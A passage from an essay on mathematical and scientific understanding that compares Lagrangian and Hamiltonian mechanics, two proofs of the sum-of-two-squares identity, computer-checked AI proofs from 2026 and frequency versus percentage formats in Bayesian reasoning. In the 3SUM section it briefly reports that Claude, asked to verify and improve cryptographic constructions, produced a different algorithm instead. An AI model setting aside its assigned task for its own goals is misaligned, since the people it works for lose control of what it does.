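The law of motion for the distance then gives −*α*²/*mr*³ − *V*′(*r*), and the first term has the wrong sign. Suppose a particle of mass 1, with no force acting on it, moves in a straight line at speed 1 and passes the centre at a distance of 1. Its angular momentum is 1. One unit of time after the closest point, its distance is √2 (about 1.41), and after two units it is √5 (about 2.24). At the closest point, the distance has stopped shrinking and is about to grow, so *u* must be increasing. The correct formula gives an increase at a rate of 1, but the shortcut gives a decrease at the same rate, as if a force were pulling the particle inward.

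Students do make this mistake. In the Physics Forums thread *radial equation for two body central forces*, one user worked through both calculations and asked why one of them is wrong. In *Contradicting Effective Potentials for Kepler's Problem*, gitano had found that the substitution works in the formula for the energy but not in the Lagrangian. It fails there because the Lagrangian law requires finding the slope with the angular velocity held fixed. After the substitution, the angular velocity changes with *r*, so the slope comes out differently. The Hamiltonian law requires holding the angular momentum fixed, which is what replacing it with a constant does.

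There are two ways to get the right answer from the Lagrangian. One is to find the slope first and substitute for *ω* afterwards, which turns *mrω*² into *α*²/*mr*³. The other is to use a different function, the Routhian. The University of Rhode Island's *Central Force Motion*, a set of lecture notes, obtains it by subtracting *αω* from the Lagrangian:

*R* = ½*mu*² − *α*²/2*mr*² − *V*(*r*)

This contains only one changing coordinate and gives the correct sign. It mixes the two formulations, since it describes the angle by its momentum and the distance by its velocity.

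The two formulations meet Hunt's criterion. A person using the Hamiltonian needs to know the angular momentum but can ignore the angular velocity, while a person using the Lagrangian has to keep track of the angular velocity or know a safe way to remove it. The formulations are also equivalent in this case, because anyone who knows *m* and *r* can work out the velocities from the momenta and vice versa, provided the particle is not at the centre. (Thomas Barrett's general proof of equivalence covers a large class of systems but not all.) Yet the example gives no question that only one of the two people can answer. Both get the same equation for the distance and, if they are careful, will predict the same orbits.

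### Whether the explanation is really the same

An explanationist can deny that equivalent formulations give the same explanation, since one may describe the world in more fundamental terms and therefore explain more. Jill North argues that Hamiltonian mechanics is more fundamental than Lagrangian mechanics, and Erik Curiel argues that classical mechanics is Lagrangian and not Hamiltonian. If either is right, the difference in understanding comes with a difference in explanation.

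Hunt replies that explanationists cannot consistently make this move. To absorb every rival theory of understanding, they need a definition of explanation broad enough that whatever a rival describes as understanding counts as knowledge of an explanation. With a definition that broad, he says, they have no grounds for ruling out the interpretation on which the two formulations are equally good. But if they recognise only one kind of explanation, they can no longer absorb all their rivals.

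This works against Khalifa's strategy, but not against someone like North, who need not absorb every rival. Against such opponents, Hunt asks the reader to imagine two worlds in which every measurement comes out the same, although one formulation is more fundamental in the first world and neither is in the second. Someone who did the calculation could see that one method requires information the other does not, even without being able to tell which world they lived in. North could still be right about our world, but the argument shows that one can recognise the difference between the methods without first settling what is fundamental. This fits the fact that North and Curiel favour opposite formulations. Appealing to what is fundamental also does not help with numerals, since it would be strange to suppose that 73 × 27 is really an Arabic fact or a Roman one.

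### Whether only the concepts change

Hunt adapts a second reply from Khalifa's criticism of Lipton. According to this reply, the explanation is indeed the same, but someone who learns the Hamiltonian formulation comes to understand a new mathematical tool, not why the planet moves as it does. Hunt would then have mistaken a difference in people's grasp of concepts for a difference in their understanding of the world.

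Hunt replies that understanding an explanation cannot be separated so neatly from understanding the event it explains. Explanationists themselves say that to understand why something happens is to grasp an explanation of it. Grasping an explanation requires representing it somehow, and representing it requires concepts. Hunt concludes that a nontrivial difference in how someone understands an explanation leads to a difference in how they understand the event. His view differs here from the ability account because he holds that what a formulation requires a person to know is a feature of the formulation and does not depend on the person's skill.

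The answer shows that understanding an event requires some concepts, but not that changing the concepts changes the understanding. The word "nontrivial" makes this easy to miss. Writing V for 5 also changes how a person represents an explanation, and Hunt excludes that change because it doesn't affect what the person needs to know. But the explanationist disputes that a change in what the person needs to know is a change in their understanding of the event.

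Hunt's case is stronger if we consider what a person might fail to notice. With the angular momentum fixed, the planet's distance from the sun changes in a way that does not depend on its angle. This is a fact about the planet rather than the mathematics, and it follows from both formulations. The Hamiltonian makes it hard to miss, but a person could use the Lagrangian correctly for years, calculating distance and angle together, and never notice it. An explanationist can say that this person only partly grasps the explanation. That seems right, but both formulations contain the whole explanation, so how much of it a person grasps must depend on something besides the facts they have been given.

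## A theorem with two proofs, and proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians often publish new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts, even though one proof is enough to establish that a theorem is true. Avigad (2026) argues in *Mathematical Understanding* that people also look to proofs for understanding, and gives as an example two short proofs of the same fact about whole numbers.

In the *Arithmetica*, Diophantus noted that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is a sum of two squares in two ways, as 7² + 4² and as 8² + 1². In general, if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product.

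For the algebraic proof, let the numbers be *a*² + *b*² and *c*² + *d*², and multiply them out:

```
(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²
                   = (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)
                   = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²
```

With 2, 1, 3 and 2 for the four letters, the last line is 4² + 7² = 65. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the proof, but Avigad thinks it leaves the result mysterious. The mysterious step is the second line, which adds −2*abcd* and +2*abcd* without explanation. The two terms cancel, so adding them is valid, but a reader may wonder how anyone thought of them.

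The other proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i*² = −1. The conjugate of *a* + *bi* is *a* − *bi*. Multiplying the two gives *a*² − *b*²*i*² = *a*² + *b*², which is called the norm of *a* + *bi*. So a sum of two squares is the same thing as the norm of a Gaussian integer.

The number −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*, and every rule of addition and multiplication that holds for one holds for the other. A correct calculation therefore stays correct if one writes −*i* for *i* throughout. It follows that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates. Write *N* for the norm and α′ for the conjugate of α. Then:

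*N*(αβ) = (αβ)(α′β′) = (αα′)(ββ′) = *N*(α)*N*(β)

If the two numbers are *N*(α) and *N*(β), their product is *N*(αβ), which is a sum of two squares. For 65, (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 6 + 4*i* + 3*i* + 2*i*² = 4 + 7*i*, and the norm of 4 + 7*i* is 4² + 7².

Both proofs contain the same identity. In general, (*a* + *bi*)(*c* + *di*) = (*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)*i*, so the equation *N*(αβ) = *N*(α)*N*(β), written out in letters, gives the first and last lines of the algebraic proof. But now the origin of *ac* − *bd* is obvious, because it is the part of the product without *i*, and its minus sign comes from *i*².

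The difference shows when the question is new, such as why 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways. The reason is that 3 − 2*i* has the same norm as 3 + 2*i*, so (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i* both have norm 65. A reader of the algebraic proof can get 8² + 1² by swapping the 3 and the 2, but has less reason to try it. With norms, extending the result to 5 × 13 × 17 = 1105 is routine. Since 17 = 4² + 1², multiplying 4 + 7*i* and 8 − *i* by either 4 + *i* or 4 − *i* gives four ways of writing 1105: 9² + 32², 23² + 24², 33² + 4² and 31² + 12².

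The Gaussian proof also works when the theorem is about numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*², such as 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1². Replacing *i* with √−2 changes the norm to *a*² + 2*b*² and leaves the rest of the proof the same. For example, (1 + √−2)(3 + √−2) = 1 + 4√−2, so 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². The algebraic proof does not indicate which terms to add and subtract for numbers of this form.

Readers of either proof can find an error. For example, if someone writes *ac* + *bd* instead of *ac* − *bd*, multiplying out gives an extra 4*abcd*. Neither proof covers sums of three squares, for which the rule fails. Both 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² are sums of three squares, but their product, 15, is not.

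A reader must already be comfortable with *i* and conjugates to follow the Gaussian proof, so the algebraic proof is better for readers who aren't. The two proofs also don't contain quite the same information, because the Gaussian proof introduces a number system that doesn't appear in the algebraic one. A patient reader could in principle work out that system from the algebraic proof, since *ac* − *bd* and *ad* + *bc* amount to a rule for multiplying pairs of numbers. But mathematicians had Diophantus's example for more than a thousand years before anyone calculated with square roots of negative numbers.

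### Checking every step

Henri Poincaré asked in 1908 whether understanding a proof means checking, one by one, that its steps are correct. He answered that most people also want to know why the steps come in this order, and that they do not think they have understood the proof as long as the steps seem "engendered by caprice". The terms −2*abcd* and +2*abcd* are a small example of what he meant.

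Avigad quotes Poincaré to support the view that understanding is an ability. On this view, someone who understands a proof can justify each step, but could also have found the proof, or can find others like it. For Avigad, knowledge is the stock of definitions, theorems and proofs a person has at a given moment, and understanding is what enables the person to use that stock and add to it. If a teacher is asked what it means to say that a student understands complex analysis, the teacher will list the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply.

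Avigad once described understanding as a set of methods, but came to think this description was too detailed. What matters, for example, is that a person can recognise a statement about numbers as a special case of a theorem in algebra, however they do it. For the same reason, he leaves aside how a brain, a program or a community of researchers produces such abilities.

Avigad answers the objection that abilities are only outward signs of understanding by arguing that abilities depend on one another in ways that explain what people can do. For instance, adding long numbers requires adding single digits and keeping track of their places. This is a fair answer for arithmetic and for the Gaussian proof, where the ability to change the theorem depends on the ability to take conjugates. But the account doesn't rank readers whose abilities differ, such as one who finds new theorems easily but calculates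 badly and one with the opposite talents. Avigad accepts that talk of understanding is vague in this way.

Even a single concept may come with several sets of abilities. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that "We have many different ways to understand", a line that Collas (2026) quotes in a discussion of AI. The derivative is a familiar example. The derivative of *x*² at *x* = 3 is 6, and one can think of this 6 as:

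- the slope of the curve at that point;
- the speed, after 3 seconds, of something that has travelled *x*² metres after *x* seconds;
- the result of a rule that turns *x*² into 2*x*;
- the factor that converts a small change in *x* into a change in *x*², so that 3.01² is about 9 + 6 × 0.01 = 9.06;
- the number that ((3 + *h*)² − 9)/*h* approaches as *h* shrinks to zero.

The last is the formal definition, and you can derive the others from it. But anyone who thinks of the derivative as a slope can see why the function |*x*| has no derivative at zero, where its graph has a corner. Nobody can picture the slope of a function of 100 variables, but the idea of converting small changes in the input into small changes in the output still works. A student who has only the definition has to think of these ideas before deriving them.

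### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is one of these, and with its library of existing mathematics it can check the identity from the algebraic proof in a few lines:

```
import Mathlib

theorem two_squares (a b c d : ℤ) :
    (a^2 + b^2) * (c^2 + d^2)
      = (a*c - b*d)^2 + (a*d + b*c)^2 := by
  ring
```

Everything from "theorem" to ":=" states what there is to prove, with ℤ standing for the integers. The proof is the single word "ring". It starts a procedure that multiplies out both sides and builds a chain of elementary steps, each justified by a rule such as *xy* = *yx*. A small program at the core of Lean then checks every step. If they are all correct, the reader sees either a message that no goals remain or no message. If someone changes the minus sign to a plus, Lean reports an error.

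A person who reads this file learns that the identity is true but not why. Printing every step would not help much, because the result would be far longer than the three lines of algebra and would not explain the purpose of any step either. A Lean file could explain more if one wrote the Gaussian proof with helpful names and comments, but Lean would run only the same check on it.

NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a proof that was checked before any human understood it. In 2026 Claude, an AI model developed by Anthropic, proved a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the better known determinant is *ad* − *bc*. Fast methods exist for calculating determinants, even for large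 tables. Claude proved that no method using only additions and multiplications is comparably fast for permanents.

Lean accepted the proof, as did a second checker written independently by other programmers. Anthropic also stated in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Someone still has to read the formal statement, because Lean checks that the proof establishes that statement, not that the statement matches what mathematicians mean by Valiant's conjecture. Reading the rest may not be feasible. In September 2026, for example, Claude finished a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines, which would take five months to read at one line a second, day and night.

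Before proof assistants, mathematicians had a practical reason to understand proofs. A single wrong step can ruin a formal proof, but Avigad suggests that people can rely on long informal proofs because they understand them and do not have to check them symbol by symbol. Lean removes that reason, though Thurston had already argued that it was not the main one. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the result, and arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

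### Answers and understanding in 2026

The same complaint arose on a larger scale in September 2026. On 8 September, the AI company OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Its 166-page paper contained little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. Three days later, Tao (2026) announced a joint declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, under the title "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics".

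The medallists did not dispute that AI could solve major problems. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that they called problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They wrote that solving a famous problem used to be a sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then studied and simplified over a long period (Digi24, *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, in Romanian). They added that hurried announcements leave no time to write up a solution properly or isolate its new methods (Vedomosti, *Ведущие математики мира заявили об опасности ИИ для науки*, 2026).

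One of the best illustrations comes from a medallist who did not sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. Starting with cubes, he looked at the differences between neighbouring ones, then at the differences between those:

```
Cubes            1     8    27    64   125
Differences         7    19    37    61
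Again                 12    18    24
Again                     6     6
```

He failed to prove anything about Fermat's theorem, but he discovered that repeatedly taking differences between consecutive *n*th powers always leads to the constant *n*! (1 × 2 × … × *n*). He would not have learned this from being told that the theorem was true, or from a certificate that somebody's proof was correct.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees with the medallists. He grants that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "not canonical but relative". Mathematicians constantly use theorems whose proofs they have not digested, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. He thinks a machine's verified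 proof adds to the tools available. He is right that using a theorem is an ability that requires no knowledge of its proof. But a reader who knows only that the theorem is true can't adapt its proof to another problem.

### A proof that a model found and people rewrote

This soon became a practical matter in computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The usual methods for finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* places on a network take about *n*³ steps. After decades of attempts to reduce these exponents, researchers hypothesized that no method could reduce either one, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, reducing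 the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent alone would save about 1 per cent of the steps, and the method's enormous fixed overhead outweighs the saving. The result's value is almost entirely intellectual. It disproves two beliefs about what is possible and provides a new technique to learn from.

An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and Claude developed the algorithm instead, producing 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. Anthropic then gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had once tried a similar approach without success.

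To see the algorithm's main idea, suppose a town has many people and relatively few clubs, and someone wants to know how many clubs each pair of people on a given list has in common. They could check the clubs separately for each pair, or use a fast method of multiplying tables of numbers, which finds the answer for every pair in town, listed or not. Claude's algorithm uses a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but skips the calculations that matter only for unlisted pairs. Other researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM and the shortest-route problem into problems of this kind.

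Alman and Vassilevska Williams report what they did with it:

- They kept essentially the same main algorithm, but presented it differently and with other numerical settings.
- They dropped Claude's own way of connecting the algorithm to a problem about triangles in networks and used connections already in the literature.
- They added a version that answers questions about pairs not known in advance, and used it to refute several further conjectures.
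- They left out some slightly faster algorithms, which they had produced with Claude, because these were much more complicated.

They also avoided the language of tensors, in which specialists normally describe such algorithms. They did this partly to help readers who don't know it, and partly because the argument depends on which calculations the wanted answers share. Tensor language is meant to bring out what matters in most algorithms, and it often hides such details by design.

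When the paper was complete, Anthropic had a model write the main results in Lean, together with everything they rely on, and Lean accepted them.

A second rewriting followed in the same month. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, accepted weaker exponents in return for a shorter argument. It rests on a strange recipe for calculating *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂, which is a case of an older identity by Arnold Schönhage. Set *p*₃ = 0 and *q*₃ = −*q*₁ − *q*₂, and choose any numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃. For each *j* from 1 to 3, work out

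(*x*₁ + *p*ⱼ)(*y*ⱼ + *q*ⱼ) + (*x*₂ − *p*ⱼ)*y*ⱼ

and add up the results. Then subtract (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃).

For 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, the *p*s are 1, 2 and 0 and the *q*s are 3, 4 and −7. If the *x*s are 5 and 1 and the *y*s are 2, 0 and 1, the six products are 30, 0, 28, 0, −30 and 1, which add up to 29. Subtracting 6 × 3 = 18 leaves 11.

This uses seven multiplications to compute what two would. A reader can verify that everything cancels and still, like Poincaré's readers, not know why anyone would do it. The reason is that the *x*s and *y*s don't affect the answer, so one can choose them to make many different answers share the same six products. Karingula and Lovett choose them so that each of these products is used in at least 81 answers, which works out to only about one shared product for every 13 answers. The seventh product is used in only one answer and can be skipped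 if that answer isn't needed. A reader who understands this could search for other recipes that do the same job, and would know what to look for.

There is some evidence that people who worked through the proof gained abilities of this kind. Alman and Vassilevska Williams can identify the method's limits. It needs the number of clubs to be below about the 0.12th power of the number of people, and it does not obviously extend to finding four numbers that add up to zero. But all four researchers had help from AI. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude for writing and checking, while Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications. Nobody compared readers of the original proof with readers of the rewritten versions, and the researchers' expertise may account for much of what they could do.

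Rewriting of this kind also takes time that mathematicians may not have. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, all from one model. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic each said their models had disproved another hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo had helped to propose. He told the news agency AFP, in an interview published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*, that a human solver also shares the thinking behind a solution, and that this thinking is often worth more than the solution.

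### Whether it is still the same proof

An obvious objection is that a rewritten proof is a different proof. If so, readers who understand it better do so because its structure changed, and the example doesn't show whether presentation matters.

The objection is right about part of the 3SUM proof, because Claude's connection to the triangle problem is a different argument from the published ones. Karingula and Lovett also changed the argument, with an explicit rule for sharing products and a simpler way of counting the calculations, though they credit the central idea to Alman and Vassilevska Williams. The objection is weaker against the main algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams consider essentially unchanged. Whether a revised proof is still the same proof depends, like any claim about structure, on which relations have to match. Few revisions leave a proof the same if every inference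 must correspond, but many do if only the plan must, which is closer to how mathematicians talk. Avigad, for instance, refers to four versions of one proof that Richard Dedekind published in the nineteenth century. But Poincaré complained that a reader can check all the steps without seeing the plan, so defining sameness by the plan already includes much of what the reader is supposed to understand.

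The algebraic proof about squares avoids the difficulty, because a remark can improve it without changing any step. The remark is that *a*²*c*² + *b*²*d*² becomes the square of *ac* − *bd* when −2*abcd* is added, and *a*²*d*² + *b*²*c*² becomes the square of *ad* + *bc* when +2*abcd* is added, so adding both terms completes two squares and leaves the total unchanged. A reader who knows this can go back to numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*² and find the terms to add, which are −4*abcd* and +4*abcd*. The result is (*ac* − 2*bd*)² + 2(*ad* + *bc*)², obtained without using √−2.

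A defender of formal structure can say that the remark adds information, and that a patient reader could have worked it out. Both points are fair, and the second leaves room for the weaker claim that the remark changes only the effort of understanding the proof. But the remark explains why somebody took a step. The proof was already complete without it, and in a Lean file it would be a comment, which Lean skips when checking the proof.

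## A medical test result given as percentages or as counts

In many experiments, psychologists have given people the same small mathematical problem in different forms. A standard example is about cancer screening.

A 40-year-old woman goes for routine screening. The probability that she has breast cancer is 1%. If she has it, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80%. If she doesn't, the probability of a positive mammogram is 9.6%. Her mammogram is positive. How likely is she to have cancer?

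In 1982 David Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 doctors put the answer to such a problem between 70% and 80%. It is about 7.8%. Bayes' rule gives this figure by dividing the probability of having cancer and testing positive by the probability of testing positive at all:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078

Here is the same problem as counts:

```
                   1,000 women
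                 /             \
        10 with cancer     990 without
          /      \           /      \
         8        2         95      895
     positive  negative  positive  negative
```

The test is positive for 8 + 95 = 103 women, and 8 of them have cancer. That is again 7.8%.

Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies. They come from splitting one group of people, so the sizes of the smaller groups reflect how common the disease is. Other counts can mislead. A researcher who tests 100 women with cancer and 100 without will get about 80 positives from the first group and 10 from the second. Dividing 80 by 90 gives 89%, which is far too high for screening, because half of the women in this study have cancer.

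### What students did with each version

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 15 problems like this to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student attempted every problem in two versions, one with percentages and one with counts, in sessions a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the percentage versions and 46% of the count versions.

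Their mistakes with percentages followed a few patterns. In the cancer problem, these would give answers of 80% (the probability of a positive test for a woman with cancer), 0.8% (1% times 80%, without the final division) or 70.4% (80% minus 9.6%).

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also tried shorter versions that gave only the two figures needed for the final step. With percentages, these are the 10.3% of women who test positive and the 0.8% who have cancer and test positive. With counts, they are 103 and 8 out of 1,000. The success rates were 28% with percentages and 50% with counts. The answer in both versions is one figure divided by the other, so the remaining gap may partly reflect how the questions were asked. Students with percentages had to give a probability, while students with counts filled in "___ out of ___" and could write "8 out of 103" without dividing. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby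 found that the advantage of counts fell by about half when the question was in one form and the information in the other.

Later experiments confirmed the advantage of counts but found much lower success rates. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found average success rates of 4% with percentages and 24% with counts, so about three out of four people failed even with counts. Practice may explain part of the difference from the Salzburg results, because each student there worked through 30 problems and did somewhat better in the second session.

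### Turning counts back into percentages

To study how people go wrong, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, gave 180 students in Regensburg one problem with percentages and another with counts. Most of the students were training to teach mathematics. The problems were about heroin users with needle marks and drunk drivers who cause accidents. The question in the count version asked for a "proportion" so that students could answer in either form. All students had to write down their calculations.

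Of the students with counts, 49% converted them into probabilities and calculated with those. Only 18% of the students with percentages converted them into counts. These are the shares of correct answers across the two problems:

| Version received | Calculated with counts | Calculated with percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 61% | 9% |
| Percentages | 53% | 13% |

Whether students calculated with counts or percentages mattered far more than which they were given. Half of those given counts converted them to percentages before calculating, and then did no better than students who were given percentages.

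Weber and colleagues compare this to an experiment that Abraham Luchins published in 1942. He taught people a complicated way to measure water with three jars, and most of them kept using it on problems that had a much simpler solution. German schools teach probability mainly through fractions and percentages, and some students may also have felt that counting people was not proper mathematics.

Students chose their own method, so the better mathematicians may have chosen counts. Some evidence suggests otherwise. The 42 students preparing to teach at academic secondary schools solved 50% of their problems, compared with 21% for everyone else, but they were no more likely to use counts.

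### Whether the two versions contain the same information

A reader can calculate the percentages from the full set of counts, since 10 out of 1,000 is 1%, 8 out of 10 is 80% and 95 out of 990 is 9.6%. The reader can also work out the counts from the percentages by choosing a round number of women, such as 1,000. The two versions are therefore informationally equivalent, apart from rounding. Weber and colleagues also cite a proof that the rules for natural frequencies are isomorphic to the rules of probability.

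Counts from real patients also show how much evidence there is, which percentages alone do not. A doctor who has seen 8 cases of a disease among 103 people with a symptom gets the same percentage as one who has seen 800 among 10,300, but has much less reason to trust it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage avoided this difference by writing "out of every 1,000 women", which gives no sample size.

The other exception is their short version. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call it mathematically equivalent to the long one because it gives the same answer to the question about a positive test. But only the long version lets readers work out the chance of cancer after a negative test, which is 2 in 897, or about 0.2%. The short version gives only the 8 and the 103 and omits the 2 missed cases. The fairest comparison is therefore between the long versions, with 16% and 46% correct.

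The counts are easier to use than the percentages. A reader given percentages has to subtract 1% from 100%, multiply twice, add and divide, while a reader given counts only has to add and divide because someone has already done the multiplications. The number 95 is large compared with 8 because there are 99 times as many women without cancer as with it. Both numbers therefore already reflect the prevalence of the disease, so a reader can ignore the figure of 10 in 1,000 and still get the right answer, whereas ignoring the 1% in the percentage version leads to a gross error.

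But this makes counts less convenient if the prevalence changes. Suppose a clinic uses the same test on women of whom 10% have cancer. With percentages, one replaces 1% with 10% and 99% with 90%, and the answer is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.0864), or 48%. With counts, one has to split a new group of 1,000 into 100 and 900, then work out that 80 and about 86 test positive. A reader who has memorised "8 out of 103" as a fact about the test will greatly underestimate the chance that a woman who tests positive at this clinic has cancer.

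Counts also become unmanageable with many tests. Ten yes-or-no tests, together with the presence or absence of the disease, divide patients into 2¹¹ = 2,048 groups, and twenty tests divide them into more than two million.

### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage give an evolutionary explanation for the advantage of counts. People and other animals learned about their surroundings by encountering one case after another, long before anyone invented percentages, so the mind should handle counts better. Cosmides and Tooby went further and proposed that people have built-in reasoning mechanisms that take frequencies as input.

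The rival explanation, the nested sets account, is that counts help only because they make it easy to see which groups lie inside which. The 8 women are among both the 10 with cancer and the 103 with positive tests, and the question is about the 103. If so, anything else that makes the groups easy to see should work as well.

Girotto and Gonzalez, in *Solving probabilistic and statistical problems*, tested this with chances instead of people. For example, a woman has 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, and the test is positive in 8 of those 10. These numbers describe a single woman, but the 8 are still part of the 10, and the 10 part of the 1,000, as they would be in a count of people. They concluded that untrained people can solve such problems if the question directs them to the right groups.

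That is good evidence against a mechanism that works only on counts of events. It is weaker evidence against Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who replied to such critics that their 1995 paper already covered both nested groups and simpler arithmetic. They had also shown that describing groups of people is not enough to improve performance. In a second experiment, 15 students did no better with statements such as "80% of women with breast cancer will get positive mammographies" than with probabilities for one woman, solving 60 and 66 problems out of 540, respectively. Both accounts predict this result, since percentages of different groups don't nest and don't remove any multiplication.

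*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews several experiments that better distinguish between the accounts. If the mind is suited to counting real things, lifelike pictures of people should help more than abstract symbols. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues found no sign of this, and pictures helped only when they clarified how the groups were related. In another study, Sirota and colleagues used diagrams to train some students on problems about chances and others on problems about frequencies. Both sets of students improved about equally.

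Neither having things to count nor having every group laid out explains the whole improvement in some other studies. Joshua Tenenbaum and Tevye Krynski kept the percentages but told people that healthy women test positive because harmless cysts can show up on a mammogram. Correct answers rose from 16% to 42%. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* reports that people also reason better about probabilities for a single case when they can move the information around on cards.

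On balance, the nested sets account has the better evidence, but visible groups are only one of the things that help. The evolutionary account also adds little to the 1995 results, because Gigerenzer and Hoffrage derived their predictions by comparing the calculations each version requires, and those predictions would be the same if people learned to count at school.

### Whether people can then solve the percentage version

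Being able to solve problems with counts does not automatically enable students to solve them with percentages. In Salzburg, the same 30 students solved half of the short problems with counts but only 16% of the long ones with percentages. They had an hour for each session and could take longer. The students in Regensburg also had no time limit, and they had pocket calculators.

Most people given percentages reached a wrong answer even though they had time and paper, whereas the weaker claim would suggest that they would only be slower. A doctor who answers 75% when the correct figure is 7.8% has misunderstood what the test result means for the patient, and thinking longer about the same wrong calculation will not correct the mistake. So for readers without training, the case supports the stronger claim.

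After a short lesson, people can do almost as well with percentages as untrained people do with counts. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, spent an hour teaching 577 medical students to convert percentages into counts. The share who solved a problem with percentages rose from 36% to 64%, and the share who solved one with counts rose from 68% to 89%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and students saw the same two problems before and after the lesson. The problems were also about different things (poisonous mushrooms and men in a choir), so the gap between them may not be due only to the number format. But the improvement with percentages is large, and only eight students did worse on that problem after the lesson. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a similar result with 160 gynaecologists, of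 whom 21% could interpret a positive mammogram before such training and 87% afterwards.

Some of the improvement may come from practice alone. Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, gave 256 members of the public problems with counts. Some saw highlighted text or animations and found out whether each answer was right, while others just solved the problems. The groups' average accuracy rose from between 31% and 49% to between 54% and 74% after practice, and was still between 54% and 67% eight to ten days later. The highlighting, animations and feedback made no consistent difference. People who had practised with only positive or only negative results also did well with the other kind, so they had learned more than one sequence of steps. But every problem used counts, so the experiment does not show whether practice with counts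 helps with percentages.

Longer studies summarised by Fenwick and colleagues suggest that people retain what they learn better when they train with counts than with Bayes' rule. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to put percentages into the rule and others to convert them into counts. Right after training, the rule group got about 60% of answers right and the counts group 75% to 90%. Five weeks later, the rule group had fallen to about 20%, while the counts group had hardly declined. In a study of medical students by Stephanie Kurzenhäuser and Ulrich Hoffrage, 47% of those who had learned to use counts gave correct answers two months later, compared with 16% of those who had learned Bayes' rule.

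What people already know also affects which method suits them. South Korean medical students who had never studied such problems gained more from counts, but those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with more training in the formula. In a study of 515 law and medical students, those who had been better at mathematics gained more from the courses.

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's formula group did much better when participants were rewarded for remembering. Its accuracy was still about 70% after five weeks, and some participants said in interviews that they had gone back and practised. For people who have learned how to work with percentages, the disadvantage is largely the extra effort, which is the weaker claim.

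## A passage and a logical rule that depend on what the reader knows

In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played 52 people a recording of a short passage that described a familiar task without naming it. The passage goes roughly as follows. You sort the items into groups, though a single pile may be enough. If you don't have the facilities, you must go somewhere else. It is wiser to do too little at once than too much, and mistakes can be costly. Afterwards you sort everything into groups again and put it away. Eventually you will use it all and have to repeat the whole cycle.

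The passage describes washing clothes. A listener who knows this can tell that the groups are whites and colours, the facilities are a washing machine, and the costly mistake might be a shrunken jumper. A listener who doesn't know the topic hears plain English words and a clear order of steps, but has no idea what anyone is doing or why.

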